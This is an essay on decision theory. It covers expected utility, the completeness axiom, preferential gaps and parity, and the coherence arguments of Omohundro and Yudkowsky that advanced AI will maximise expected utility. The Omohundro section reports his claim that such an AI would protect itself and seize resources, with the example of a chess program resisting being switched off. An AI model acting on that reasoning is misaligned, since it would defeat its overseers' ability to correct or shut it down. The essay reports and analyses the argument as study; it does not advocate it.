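# Realism about rationality and the completeness axiom: should powerful agents be expected to get what they want in the long run?

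## Preferences, utility and the claim that powerful agents get what they want

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices depend on what it believes and wants. The agent may be a person, a firm or a machine. Since about 2007, writers on the safety of artificial intelligence have used decision theory to reason about hypothetical machines that could plan and act better than people in most domains. If such a machine existed and wanted the world to be a certain way, should people expect the world to end up that way in the long run?

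A common argument for expecting powerful agents to get what they want in the long run relies on three claims: a very capable agent will have consistent preferences over everything that might happen, those preferences will amount to a single scale of value, and the agent will push the world as far up that scale as it can. People often accept or reject these claims together, although they are separate.

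Realism about rationality is the view that reasoning and intelligence have a simple and powerful general theory, as momentum does. A second claim is that capable agents have complete preferences, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. A third claim is that capable agents get what they want.

None of the three guarantees another. A simple theory of rationality might turn out to permit incomplete preferences. A chess player can rank every possible result and still lose every game for lack of skill. An agent that doesn't rank some pairs of outcomes might still be very good at bringing about the outcomes it favours.

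The claim about results can also become true by definition. In *faul_sname's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter described powerful agency as the ability to "optimize distant (in space, time, or conceptually) parts of the world" into a target state. If that is what "powerful" means, powerful agents get what they want more or less by stipulation, and the open question is whether the capable systems people build will be powerful in that sense. This definition also requires the agent to have one state, or one group of equally good states, to aim at, and whether it does depends on whether its preferences are complete.

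### Lotteries and strength of preference

In decision theory, a lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. The basic relation between lotteries is weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. We can define three other attitudes in terms of it.

- The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
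- The agent is indifferent between A and B (A ∼ B) when both hold.
- The agent has a preferential gap between A and B (A ∥ B) when neither holds.

Lotteries matter because a ranking of sure outcomes fixes only their order, while comparing gambles by their averages also requires the distances between the numbers to be meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two even gambles, one over outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other over outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 preserves the order of the outcomes but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3.

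Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to measure those distances by the risks the agent would accept. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, which is also the probability-weighted average for the lottery, 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would describe the same person equally well.

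### The four axioms and the theorem

The holiday example assumes that the person values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. In their 1944 book on game theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences justify that assumption. The modern form of their result has four axioms, which apply to all lotteries A, B and C.

- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
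- Independence: if A ≽ B, then a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise is at least as good as a lottery that gives B with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some probability *p* the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that

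A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

Here EU(L), the expected utility of a lottery L, is the sum of *p*ₖ · *u*(*o*ₖ) over its outcomes *o*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability of outcome *o*ₖ. The utility function *u* is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form *a·u* + *b* with *a* positive. An agent with such preferences is an expected utility maximiser.

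Nobody in the dispute about AI contests the mathematics. It took some years to settle because von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom explicitly, which caused great confusion, according to Fishburn and Wakker (1995). Jacob Marschak and Paul Samuelson each proposed the axiom in the early 1950s, and Edmond Malinvaud then showed that the original axioms already implied it (HET Website, *The Early Debates*). Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, has since written the proof in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks each logical step.

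Because the theorem is an "if and only if", no utility function can represent the preferences of an agent with even one preferential gap. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so if a function *u* matched the agent's preferences, the relation ≽ would hold in at least one direction between every pair of lotteries. A gap is a pair for which it holds in neither direction.

The theorem is also conditional. An agent that satisfies the axioms can be described as an expected utility maximiser, but the theorem does not establish that any particular agent satisfies them. The description also need not match anything inside the agent. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, complain that economists often rework a decision problem until the person in it looks like a utility maximiser, even when the decision process clearly doesn't involve maximising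 utility. Using the theorem to predict how machines will behave requires an argument that capable machines will satisfy the axioms. The best-known attempt is the coherence argument, which holds that advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies (courses of action worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none) and so will behave as expected utility maximisers.

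All four axioms have critics. Many people feel that no risk of death is worth $10, which conflicts with continuity, though the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a stronger objection, against independence, in the early 1950s. Suppose one of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn. In the first choice, a person can take $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many people switch to the gamble. The change affects only tickets that pay the same under both options, and under independence such tickets should not affect the choice.

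Doubts about completeness concern whether an agent must have a view on how any two options compare. Completeness looks reasonable when the options are similar, as investment portfolios are, but much less so when they are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to the age of sixty. Someone may care about both outcomes and still have no settled rate for trading one against the other.

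### Telling a gap from a tie

Indifference and a preferential gap look alike from the outside, because in both cases the agent strictly prefers neither option. Sweetening one of the options, which means improving it slightly, tells them apart.

An agent that cares about money has no strict preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If we add a dollar to the first pot, the agent strictly prefers that pot, and if we instead remove a dollar from it, the agent strictly prefers the second. Adding any amount of money to either pot, or removing any from it, creates a strict preference, so the agent was indifferent between the original pots.

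The agent might instead be choosing between a Fabergé egg and its own long-lost wedding album, and again strictly prefer neither. It certainly prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but it may still have no preference between the egg plus a dollar and the album. If so, it was not indifferent between the original egg and the album.

The test relies on transitivity. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with the dollar, and B the album. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, then since it strictly prefers A+ to A, it would have to strictly prefer A+ to B. It does not, so it was not indifferent. The test cannot show that an agent has no gap, because a large enough improvement will settle many choices even when there is one. For example, an agent with a gap between the egg and the album might well prefer the egg together with a house to the album.

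The same structure appears in ordinary life. In the philosopher Ruth Chang's best-known example, which the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) discusses, a person is choosing between careers in philosophy and law. The person prefers each career in some respects but has no fixed way to trade those respects off against each other, and a slightly higher salary in one career does not settle the choice.

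Some people doubt that preferential gaps make sense. They suspect that the chooser is nearly indifferent and that a dollar is too small to matter in a choice between an egg and an album. But the dollar does matter when the agent compares the two versions of the egg. Sceptics can also say that the agent has a preference but does not know what it is, so the apparent gap is ignorance. Sweetening alone cannot refute this, and it is harder to rule out for a person, who may discover on reflection that the album mattered more all along.

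### Why having to choose is not enough

A quick argument for completeness is that an agent offered two options must do something. If it reliably takes one, it prefers that one; if it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, it is indifferent; and there is no other possibility.

This works only if preference just means choice. Many economists use the word that way, in what is called revealed preference theory, and completeness then holds automatically whenever the agent has to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. In that sense, an agent can pick the album without judging it at least as good as the egg, just as a person can pick one career over another without deciding which is better.

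Even on the behavioural reading, the agent need not be an expected utility maximiser. Suppose the agent sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, does the same when the egg comes with a dollar, and always takes the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. If every occasional choice counts as a weak preference, as in the quick argument, then the egg is at least as good as the album, and the album is at least as good as the egg with the dollar. By transitivity, the egg alone would be at least as good as the egg with the dollar, which contradicts the fact that the agent always takes the egg with the dollar. So the agent's preferences on this reading are complete but not transitive, and the theorem requires both.

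Economists typically define a "rational" preference relation as one that is complete and transitive, as Hedges and colleagues note. This makes rational preferences complete by definition, but it is not evidence about what preferences a real machine will have. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent makes and does not require a judgement about every pair of options. Most decision theorists add a milder condition, due to Richard Jeffrey, that it should be possible to fill in the missing preferences without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality. An agent can meet this condition without filling them in.

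### What counts as getting what it wants

Success is easy to define for an agent with complete preferences. The agent gets what it wants if it reaches an outcome that it considers at least as good as any other it could bring about. If there are several such outcomes, the agent is indifferent between them. When the results of its actions are uncertain, success means choosing the lottery with the highest expected utility.

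An agent with incomplete preferences may have no best option. *Optimization and Maximization*, David Emmanuel Gray's teaching slides on the economist Amartya Sen, gives an example with three options: saving a human life, winning a sum of money, and winning a slightly larger sum. The chooser prefers the larger sum to the smaller and has a preferential gap between saving the life and either sum. No option is at least as good as both of the others, so none is best. The chooser can still rule out the smaller sum, because the larger one is strictly better. Saving the life and winning the larger sum are the maximal options, meaning that the chooser strictly prefers no available alternative to either. If the options are finite in number and strict preferences do not run in a circle, at least one option is maximal. When preferences are complete, the maximal options are the best ones.

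Sen's *Reason and Justice*, a revised version of a lecture from 2016, argues that careful reasoning can be complete when it ends at a maximal option. If Sen is right, an agent with incomplete preferences that reaches a maximal option has got what it wants in the only sense available to it. But that sense can be very weak. Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 units, each of which can either teach one person to read or help one person live to sixty. The agent wants more of both and has no rate of exchange between them. Every way of spending the whole budget is then maximal, whether it all goes to one aim or is split between the two. An observer who knows that this agent always succeeds can conclude only that it will waste none of the budget. If the agent instead valued a new reader twice as much as a person helped to reach sixty, the observer could predict 100 new readers.

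How much the difference matters depends on where the gaps lie. For prediction, an agent with a few gaps between trivial options is almost the same as an agent with none. If an agent had a gap between every pair of outcomes, every outcome would be maximal, and the claim that the agent gets what it wants would be uninformative because it would be true of any outcome.

Decision theorists have proposed further rules for choosing among maximal options. One cautious rule applies to an agent whose incomplete preferences are represented by a set of utility functions, as in *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern 2018). The agent picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. If the agent with the budget used two functions, one counting new readers and the other counting people helped to reach sixty, it would split the money evenly under this rule. Its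 behaviour would then be as predictable as a maximiser's, but the prediction would depend on the rule, since another agent with exactly the same preferences might follow a different one.

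## From 1944: economists and philosophers dispute whether preferences must be complete

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed completeness in their 1944 book but doubted it, conceding that a person may not always be able to say which of two options he prefers. They remarked that a theory without the assumption was possible and would describe an option's utility by several numbers instead of one, but they did not work it out. Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, count Francis Anscombe, a later founder of the theory of choice under uncertainty, among those who shared the doubt. They point out that someone may fail to rank two options simply because he knows too little about them.

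By itself this is a mild complaint, since every axiom of utility theory is an idealisation. The mathematician Robert Aumann made a stronger one in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms because he found it hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. He argued that some choices are too complex for intuition, and that others are purely hypothetical and a person may feel unable to answer honestly about them.

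In one of Aumann's examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery when the chances are reversed. Under the usual axioms, some exact chance of coffee must leave the person indifferent. The holiday example, in which a 3/4 chance of Cardiff was as good as a sure trip to Bangkok, depends on finding such a point. Aumann doubted that a person must name that point to be rational.

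### Utility theory without the axiom

Aumann dropped completeness and kept transitivity and independence. Continuity needs rewording, because the usual version requires the very break-even point that the cocoa drinker declines to name. The replacements require, roughly, that preferences do not jump when probabilities change by arbitrarily small amounts. Aumann proved that an agent who satisfies these axioms still has a utility function, at least when the basic outcomes are finite in number, and that the function meets a one-way condition:

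if A ≻ B, then EU(A) > EU(B).

If preferences are complete, the converse also holds, so the agent prefers A to B whenever EU(A) exceeds EU(B). If they are incomplete, EU(A) can exceed EU(B) even though the agent has a preferential gap between A and B. Many different functions can meet the condition for the same agent. An agent that maximised any one of them would always choose a maximal option, because any option it strictly preferred to its choice would have had a higher expected utility, but which maximal option it chose would depend on the function. Aumann (1964) corrected two further theorems from the paper. One was false as stated, and holds only if a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences or if a stronger continuity condition replaces the original.

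Because the condition runs one way, nobody can work out from a single function where the agent's gaps are. A multi-utility representation, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, established for lotteries, solves this by using a set U of utility functions:

A ≽ B exactly when EUᵤ(A) ≥ EUᵤ(B) for every function *u* in U.

The agent strictly prefers A to B when A scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. If A scores higher on one function and B on another, the agent has a gap between them. Here is an example with two functions and three options, where A− is a slightly worse version of A.

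| Option | *u*₁ | *u*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A− | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

The agent strictly prefers A to A−, because A scores higher on both functions. It has a gap between A and B, and between A− and B, because B scores lower than either on *u*₁ and higher on *u*₂. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, souring A to A− would make it prefer B, but here it does not.

If the agent merged the two functions into one, giving *u*₁ a weight of *w* and *u*₂ a weight of 1 − *w*, option A would score 1 + 2*w* and option B would score 3 − 2*w*. The agent would then prefer A if *w* were above 1/2 and B if it were below. At 1/2, the agent would be indifferent between A and B, which would both score 2, but would prefer B to A−, which would score 1.9. Every choice of weight produces complete preferences, so an agent with the gap has not settled on a weight.

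Dubra and colleagues showed that such a set of functions exists for any preferences that satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, provided that the space of prizes is compact, a technical condition that every finite list of prizes meets. Any two sets that represent the same preferences differ only in harmless ways, such as adding the average of *u*₁ and *u*₂ to the set above. This changes none of the agent's preferences, because an option that scores at least as high on both functions also does so on their average. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore weigh outcomes by their probabilities and never prefer an option that scores lower on every function, even though it has no single scale on which to place the options.

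Gaps can come from beliefs as well as from values. Suppose someone considers every probability from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable for whether a new medicine will work. A bet that pays $100 if it works then has an expected payoff between $30 and $70. The person may have a gap between the bet and a sure $50, and another between the bet and a sure $51. Zaffalon and Miranda trace how Truman Bewley and others extended the theory to such cases with sets of expected utilities. The axioms for these cases differ from one work to the next, and separating an agent's beliefs from its values requires additional axioms.

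### The small-improvement argument

These theorems describe agents with gaps in their preferences, but they leave open whether a rational agent could have such gaps. The best-known argument that one could comes from the philosophers Joseph Raz, writing in the 1980s, and Ruth Chang. A person could succeed as a lawyer or a clarinettist and, after careful thought, judges neither career better than the other. A slightly higher salary would improve the clarinet career, yet it still would not seem better than the legal one. The sweetening test, applied to the value of the careers themselves, then implies that the two original careers are not equally good either.

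If the argument works, a well-informed person who neither prefers one of the careers nor is indifferent between them has not overlooked anything, and reason does not require completeness.

One reply is that people may simply not know how the options compare. Someone holding a stone in each hand may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after a gram is added to one, although one stone is heavier or they weigh the same. Donald Regan took a similar view of value in general. He thought that one career is better than another or they are equally good, but that people cannot always know which. Chang answers with a case where ignorance is less plausible. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and asks which tastes better to him. He is the authority on that question, yet he may find that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. This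 answer has some force, but people can misjudge their own tastes, particularly when the differences are small.

A large improvement would avoid this difficulty, since anyone would notice it. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* discusses a challenge to the small-improvement argument, then considers versions with a huge improvement, which seem more promising. Some of its examples involve options that combine a good feature with a bad one, and it defends the possibility that such an option is neither positive, negative nor even roughly neutral.

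### Parity, vagueness and indeterminacy

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that the two careers are incomparable. In her view they are "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equally good. She also thinks people cannot justify a choice between options that do not compare at all, so widespread incomparability would undermine practical reasoning.

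Her main argument for parity concerns artists. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and a slight improvement in either would not change that. But Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary, very bad sculptor. Chang imagines a line of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the one before. She claims that such a small difference cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Since Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, he must also be comparable with Michelangelo. None of the three standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, so some fourth relation must.

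Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this reasoning resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but anyone who keeps applying that rule will end up calling a single grain a heap. Chang anticipated the comparison and offered a defence. Elson argues that Chang's argument could still commit the same fallacy in a way her defence does not cover, and that she could not extend the defence to cover it without assuming what she wants to prove.

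Preferences that include parity still violate the completeness axiom, because an agent that regards two options as on a par neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) therefore classes Chang as a proponent of incomparability, although she would not describe herself that way.

John Broome attributes the hard cases to vagueness. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, even to someone who knows exactly how many hairs they have. He thinks it may likewise be indefinite whether law is a better career than playing the clarinet.

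His argument considers a range of legal careers, identical except for salary. At the lowest salaries the clarinet is definitely better, and at the highest salaries law is. Suppose that for some middle range it is definitely false that either is better. The top of that range presumably has no sharp edge, so for some salaries near it, the clarinet is definitely not better and it is indefinite whether law is. Broome holds that X is better than Y whenever it is false that Y is better than X and not false that X is better than Y. This "collapsing principle" implies that law is better at those salaries, which contradicts the assumption that this was indefinite. A zone of definite incomparability would therefore need sharp edges. Broome finds this hard to believe and concludes that the whole middle range is vague.

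Completeness can hold on this account. In the example with two utility functions, each possible weight on *u*₁ is one way of making the agent's values precise. Whatever the weight, A is better than B, or B is better than A, or they are equally good. So one can say that one of the three holds, though it is indefinite which. A defender of gaps can use the same pair of functions and say that all three are false, and the mathematics does not settle which reading is right.

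Chang replies that people may respond to vague cases in ways that would be wrong in hard choices. A speaker can simply decide to call a borderline bald man bald, but a person cannot make law the better career by deciding to call it better. Johan Gustafsson sides with those who appeal to indeterminacy but rejects Broome's collapsing principle. He argues that the small-improvement argument fails because it depends on the premise that the improved clarinet career is not better than law. That premise may be indeterminate, in which case nobody can rely on it as true.

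Vagueness and a gap have much the same effect for someone who wants to predict a choice. Either way, there is no definite preference between the careers, and a small rise in salary does not create one.

### The case for completeness

Dorr and colleagues defend completeness as a matter of logic. They claim that every comparative expression, whether "taller", "cleverer" or "better", obeys a principle they call Comparability:

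if X and Y each have some degree of F, then one of them is at least as F as the other.

A thing meets the opening condition if it is at least as F as itself, which excludes things that F does not apply to. The square root of two, for example, has no height, so it is not at least as tall as itself and need not be comparable in height to the Eiffel Tower.

Dorr and colleagues begin with principles about comparatives that most of their opponents accept. If John is "glofer" than Mary, and Mary is glofer than Fred, then John is glofer than Fred, and listeners can see this without knowing what "glof" means. This suggests that transitivity belongs to the logic of "more" and "-er". They argue that Comparability has a similar status, because without it we can't explain why several patterns of inference seem plainly valid.

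Suppose that law is a good career and the clarinet is not. It seems to follow that law is the better career. The proof relies on the principle that anything at least as good as a good career is itself good. Since the clarinet is not a good career, it is not at least as good as law. Law might still not be better, because the two might be incomparable. Given Comparability, though, law must be at least as good as the clarinet, and so it is better. Someone who believes that some careers are incomparable has to reject the inference, or explain why it never happens that one of two incomparable careers is good and the other is not.

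The main objection to completeness is that words like "clever" and "good" combine several dimensions. The philosopher Hans Kamp compared Smith, who is better at mathematical problems, with Jones, who has quicker wits. Nothing in the meaning of "clever" seems to fix how much each talent counts. Derek Parfit made the same point about two painful ordeals, one longer and the other more intense, and John Maynard Keynes made it about the strength of evidence. If either Smith or Jones must be cleverer, or both equally clever, some particular weighting of the two talents would have to explain it, and there is no reason to pick one weighting over another.

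Dorr and colleagues find such arguments less compelling than they first seem. They accept that comparatives are often vague, but hold that "either P or not P" is valid even when P is vague. On that view, Smith either is cleverer than Jones or isn't, even if no amount of information would tell anyone which. The position is consistent, but those who think vague sentences can be neither true nor false will see little reason to accept it. Dorr and colleagues offer them a weaker principle: whenever X fails to be at least as F as Y, Y is at least as F as X.

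In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues use Comparability to argue for further controversial conclusions, and they acknowledge that readers who reject those conclusions may treat them as additional evidence against Comparability. Linguists who study comparatives mostly take the principle for granted, but this is weak support, because Dorr and colleagues know of no explicit argument for it in that literature.

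Comparability could be true of "better" without every rational agent having complete preferences. One career could be better than the other, yet a person might have no preference between them, perhaps because he cannot tell which is better. The relation ≽ may also not be the kind of comparative that Comparability covers. Logicians sometimes say that one claim is "at least as strong as" another when the first entails the second, and many pairs of claims are incomparable on this definition. Dorr and colleagues set such cases aside because the logicians stipulated the meaning instead of building it from "strong" in the ordinary way. A theorist who defines weak preference as scoring at least as high on every function in a set has similarly stipulated a meaning.

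Gaps in value do not guarantee gaps in preference either. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed that one thing is better than another when everyone ought to prefer it. On this view, if it is equally reasonable to prefer law or the clarinet, neither career is better, even though every individual might rank the two. Dorr and colleagues reject this analysis, objecting that people might be required either to prefer X to Y or to be indifferent between them, without being required to do one in particular. On his analysis, X would then be at least as good as Y, and Y would not be at least as good as X, yet X would not be better than Y.

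Another argument for completeness is practical. Chang and Gustafsson have both described money pumps, sequences of trades that can lead an agent with gaps in its preferences to an option worse than one it gave up. Gaps also cause problems in a single choice when the agent does not know what it will get.

### What gaps cost when outcomes are uncertain

The philosopher Caspar Hare described the problem in 2010 with a case called opaque sweetening. Suppose someone has no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, and adding a dollar to either would not create one. A fair coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and the person does not know the result. Someone then puts a dollar in the left box. Should the person prefer the left box?

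The person seems to have a reason to prefer the left box, because each box gives an even chance of the egg or the album, and the left one also gives a dollar. But the actual choice is either between the egg with a dollar and the album, or between the album with a dollar and the egg, and the person has no preference in either case. So the person knows in advance that looking inside the boxes would remove any reason to prefer the left one.

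Hare concluded that the person should take the dollar. A multi-utility representation gives the same answer. If the egg scores (3, 1), the album scores (1, 3) and a dollar adds 0.1 to each score, the left box has expected scores of (2.1, 2.1) and the right box (2, 2). Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti have studied an axiom that gives the opposite answer. Under this axiom, an agent that has a gap between the contents of the two boxes however the coin landed also has a gap between the boxes themselves. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, points out that such an agent would fail to prefer a lottery that replaces every prize with a better one at the same odds.

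Lederman proposes a weaker principle, Negative Dominance, under which an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another only if it strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Preferring the left box is consistent with this, because that box might contain the egg with a dollar, which is better than the egg alone. When preferences are complete, Negative Dominance reduces to the principle, which everyone accepts, that one lottery is at least as good as another if every outcome of the first is at least as good as every outcome of the second.

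His example is a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. The trade (4, −2) gains him four apples and loses him two oranges. He has a gap between this trade and the status quo, (0, 0), and another between (−2, 4) and the status quo. Someone offers him a coin toss between the two trades. On average the toss yields one more apple and one more orange, and he certainly prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0), which seems a good reason to accept. But he will end up with one of the two trades, and he prefers neither to the status quo, so under Negative Dominance he cannot strictly prefer the coin toss to the status quo.

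Lederman shows that the conflict arises even if the consumer averages only over gambles in which one fruit varies, so it does not require averaging across two kinds of fruit. With the numbers from the example, his proof runs as follows.

1. The consumer is indifferent between the status quo and an even chance of gaining or losing four apples. The same goes for oranges.
2. By independence, he is indifferent between the status quo and a lottery with a one-in-four chance of each of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
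3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each change adds fruit and takes none away, so by independence the new lottery is strictly better than the status quo.
4. The outcomes (0, 4) and (−4, 4) have the same number of oranges, and an even gamble between them is as good as (−2, 4). An even gamble between (4, 0) and (4, −4) is likewise as good as (4, −2).
5. By independence again, the whole lottery is as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). The consumer must therefore strictly prefer that coin toss to the status quo, which violates Negative Dominance.

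The proof requires the consumer to be undecided only between the status quo and each of these two trades. This means that some utility functions in the set assign an apple less value than half an orange, and others assign it more value than two oranges. Lederman also relaxes the assumption that the consumer values apple gambles exactly at their average, so the result covers people who dislike risk or care less about each additional apple.

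An agent with such gaps cannot satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance while valuing gambles over a single fruit at their average. The standard multi-utility approach keeps independence and drops Negative Dominance. Adding certain unusual functions to the set of utility functions would restore Negative Dominance, but the agent would then no longer value single-fruit gambles at their average. Lederman explores dropping independence instead. He proves that a theory with Negative Dominance is consistent if agents average only over lotteries whose outcomes are all comparable with one another. On this theory, the consumer can prefer an even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) to the status quo without preferring the coin toss between trades, even though both gambles average (1, 1).

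That theory is unfinished. Lederman has not yet found a simple utility formula for it, and its violations of independence need a different justification from those in Allais's paradox. People who violate independence in Allais's example may be attached to a guaranteed sum, but no guarantee is at stake in the fruit lotteries.

Completeness would remove the conflict. How strongly this supports completeness depends on how bad it is to violate Negative Dominance, and the violation looks fairly harmless when the coin toss is repeated. A consumer who accepts the toss 100 times gains both apples and oranges overall unless either trade comes up fewer than 34 times, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. Someone who expects many such offers is clearly sensible to accept each of them. But in a single toss nothing offsets the loss, and the consumer ends up with a trade that he does not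 prefer to what he had before, though he does not consider it worse.

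## From 2007: the argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility

Economists and philosophers had asked whether a rational person must have complete preferences. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked what would happen to a machine that broke the axioms of utility theory and could rewrite its own software. He argued that it would find and remove the faults that wasted its resources, and would eventually become an expected utility maximiser whatever its original design.

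Omohundro changed the question because axioms seemed a weak basis for prediction. We can't assume that a system grown from a neural network or an evolutionary algorithm obeys a particular list of axioms. But if breaking an axiom wastes the system's resources, the system has a reason to stop breaking it. He called such a fault a vulnerability, meaning anything that uses up space, time, matter or usable energy with no benefit by the agent's own standards. For example, an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and use up its fuel.

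Animals have vulnerabilities too. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours every day for a month. Evolution removes only the faults that an animal's surroundings expose, and the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. He argued that a self-improving machine would look for its faults before its surroundings exposed them.

If Omohundro was right, people could predict a good deal about advanced AI without knowing its design. He expected almost any expected utility maximiser to use its resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources and look for new ways to achieve its goals. For example, a chess program that values only the number of games it wins would try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off.

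### The step that assumes completeness

Omohundro put the proof in an appendix. *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith, 2008) summarises it roughly as follows.

1. An agent with circular preferences will pay a little for each trade around the circle and arrive back where it started with less money. So an agent without vulnerabilities has no circular preferences.
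2. Suppose the agent values a lottery between A and B at more than the probability-weighted average of its values for A and B. A bookmaker can sell it the lottery, draw the prize, and buy the prize back for less on average. If the agent values the lottery too low, the bookmaker reverses the trades.
3. An expected utility maximiser makes only trades that raise its utility or leave it unchanged, so it can't go round in a loop that loses money.

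For example, suppose the agent values A at $10 and B at nothing and pays $6 for an even chance of each. The bookmaker buys back the prize for $5 on average, and so makes about $1,000 over a thousand rounds.

The argument needs completeness to get from step 1 to step 2. Step 1 rules out circular preferences, but an agent can avoid those without having the number for every option that step 2 requires. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. Its preferences are not circular, but no utility function can represent its gaps.

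The bookmaker in step 2 also needs the agent to buy and sell a bet at the same price. The person who was unsure how likely a new medicine was to work might pay at most $30 for the $100 bet on it and refuse to sell the bet for less than $70. A bookmaker can't profit by selling this person the bet and buying it back.

Omohundro knew that the theorem required every pair of outcomes to be comparable. In a November 2007 talk, which he published alongside the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he defended this requirement by arguing that a system might face a choice between any two outcomes: "It has to make a choice!" This is the quick argument for completeness again. If preference just means choice, the gap only becomes a violation of transitivity. Step 1 does not rule out that violation, because the agent has no circle of strict preferences.

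### Yudkowsky's version

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He begins with circular preferences over pizza toppings, then turns to an agent that wants several things at once.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and hygiene training for nurses costs $10,000 and saves a hundred. If Robert pays for the transplant while he could still buy more dialysis machines, he could save more lives by moving the money. When no such move remains, his choices fit some price per life, such as $500,000: he takes the options that cost less per life and rejects those that cost more, apart from complications with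 options too large for his remaining budget. Yudkowsky does not claim that Robert has a price in mind. If Robert takes every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are none in between, his choices fit $510,000 and $590,000 equally well.

The second example drops the assumption that there is one thing to maximise. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. She gave four apples for each orange but got only two and then three apples for the oranges she traded away, so no single exchange rate explains her trades. Yudkowsky claims that whenever no consistent set of rates fits an agent's trades, some rearrangement of them would have left the agent with more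 of something and no less of anything else.

This argument is stronger than the one about circles because it yields exchange rates as well as an order. But the rate only describes trades Alice has already made. She might have had no settled rate beforehand, and if she faced the same offers again from the start, she might make equally thrifty trades that fit a different rate. The pizza example has a similar gap. Yudkowsky counts six consistent rankings of three toppings, or more if ties are possible, but someone who prefers onions to pineapple and has no view about how mushrooms compare with either also avoids paying to go in circles.

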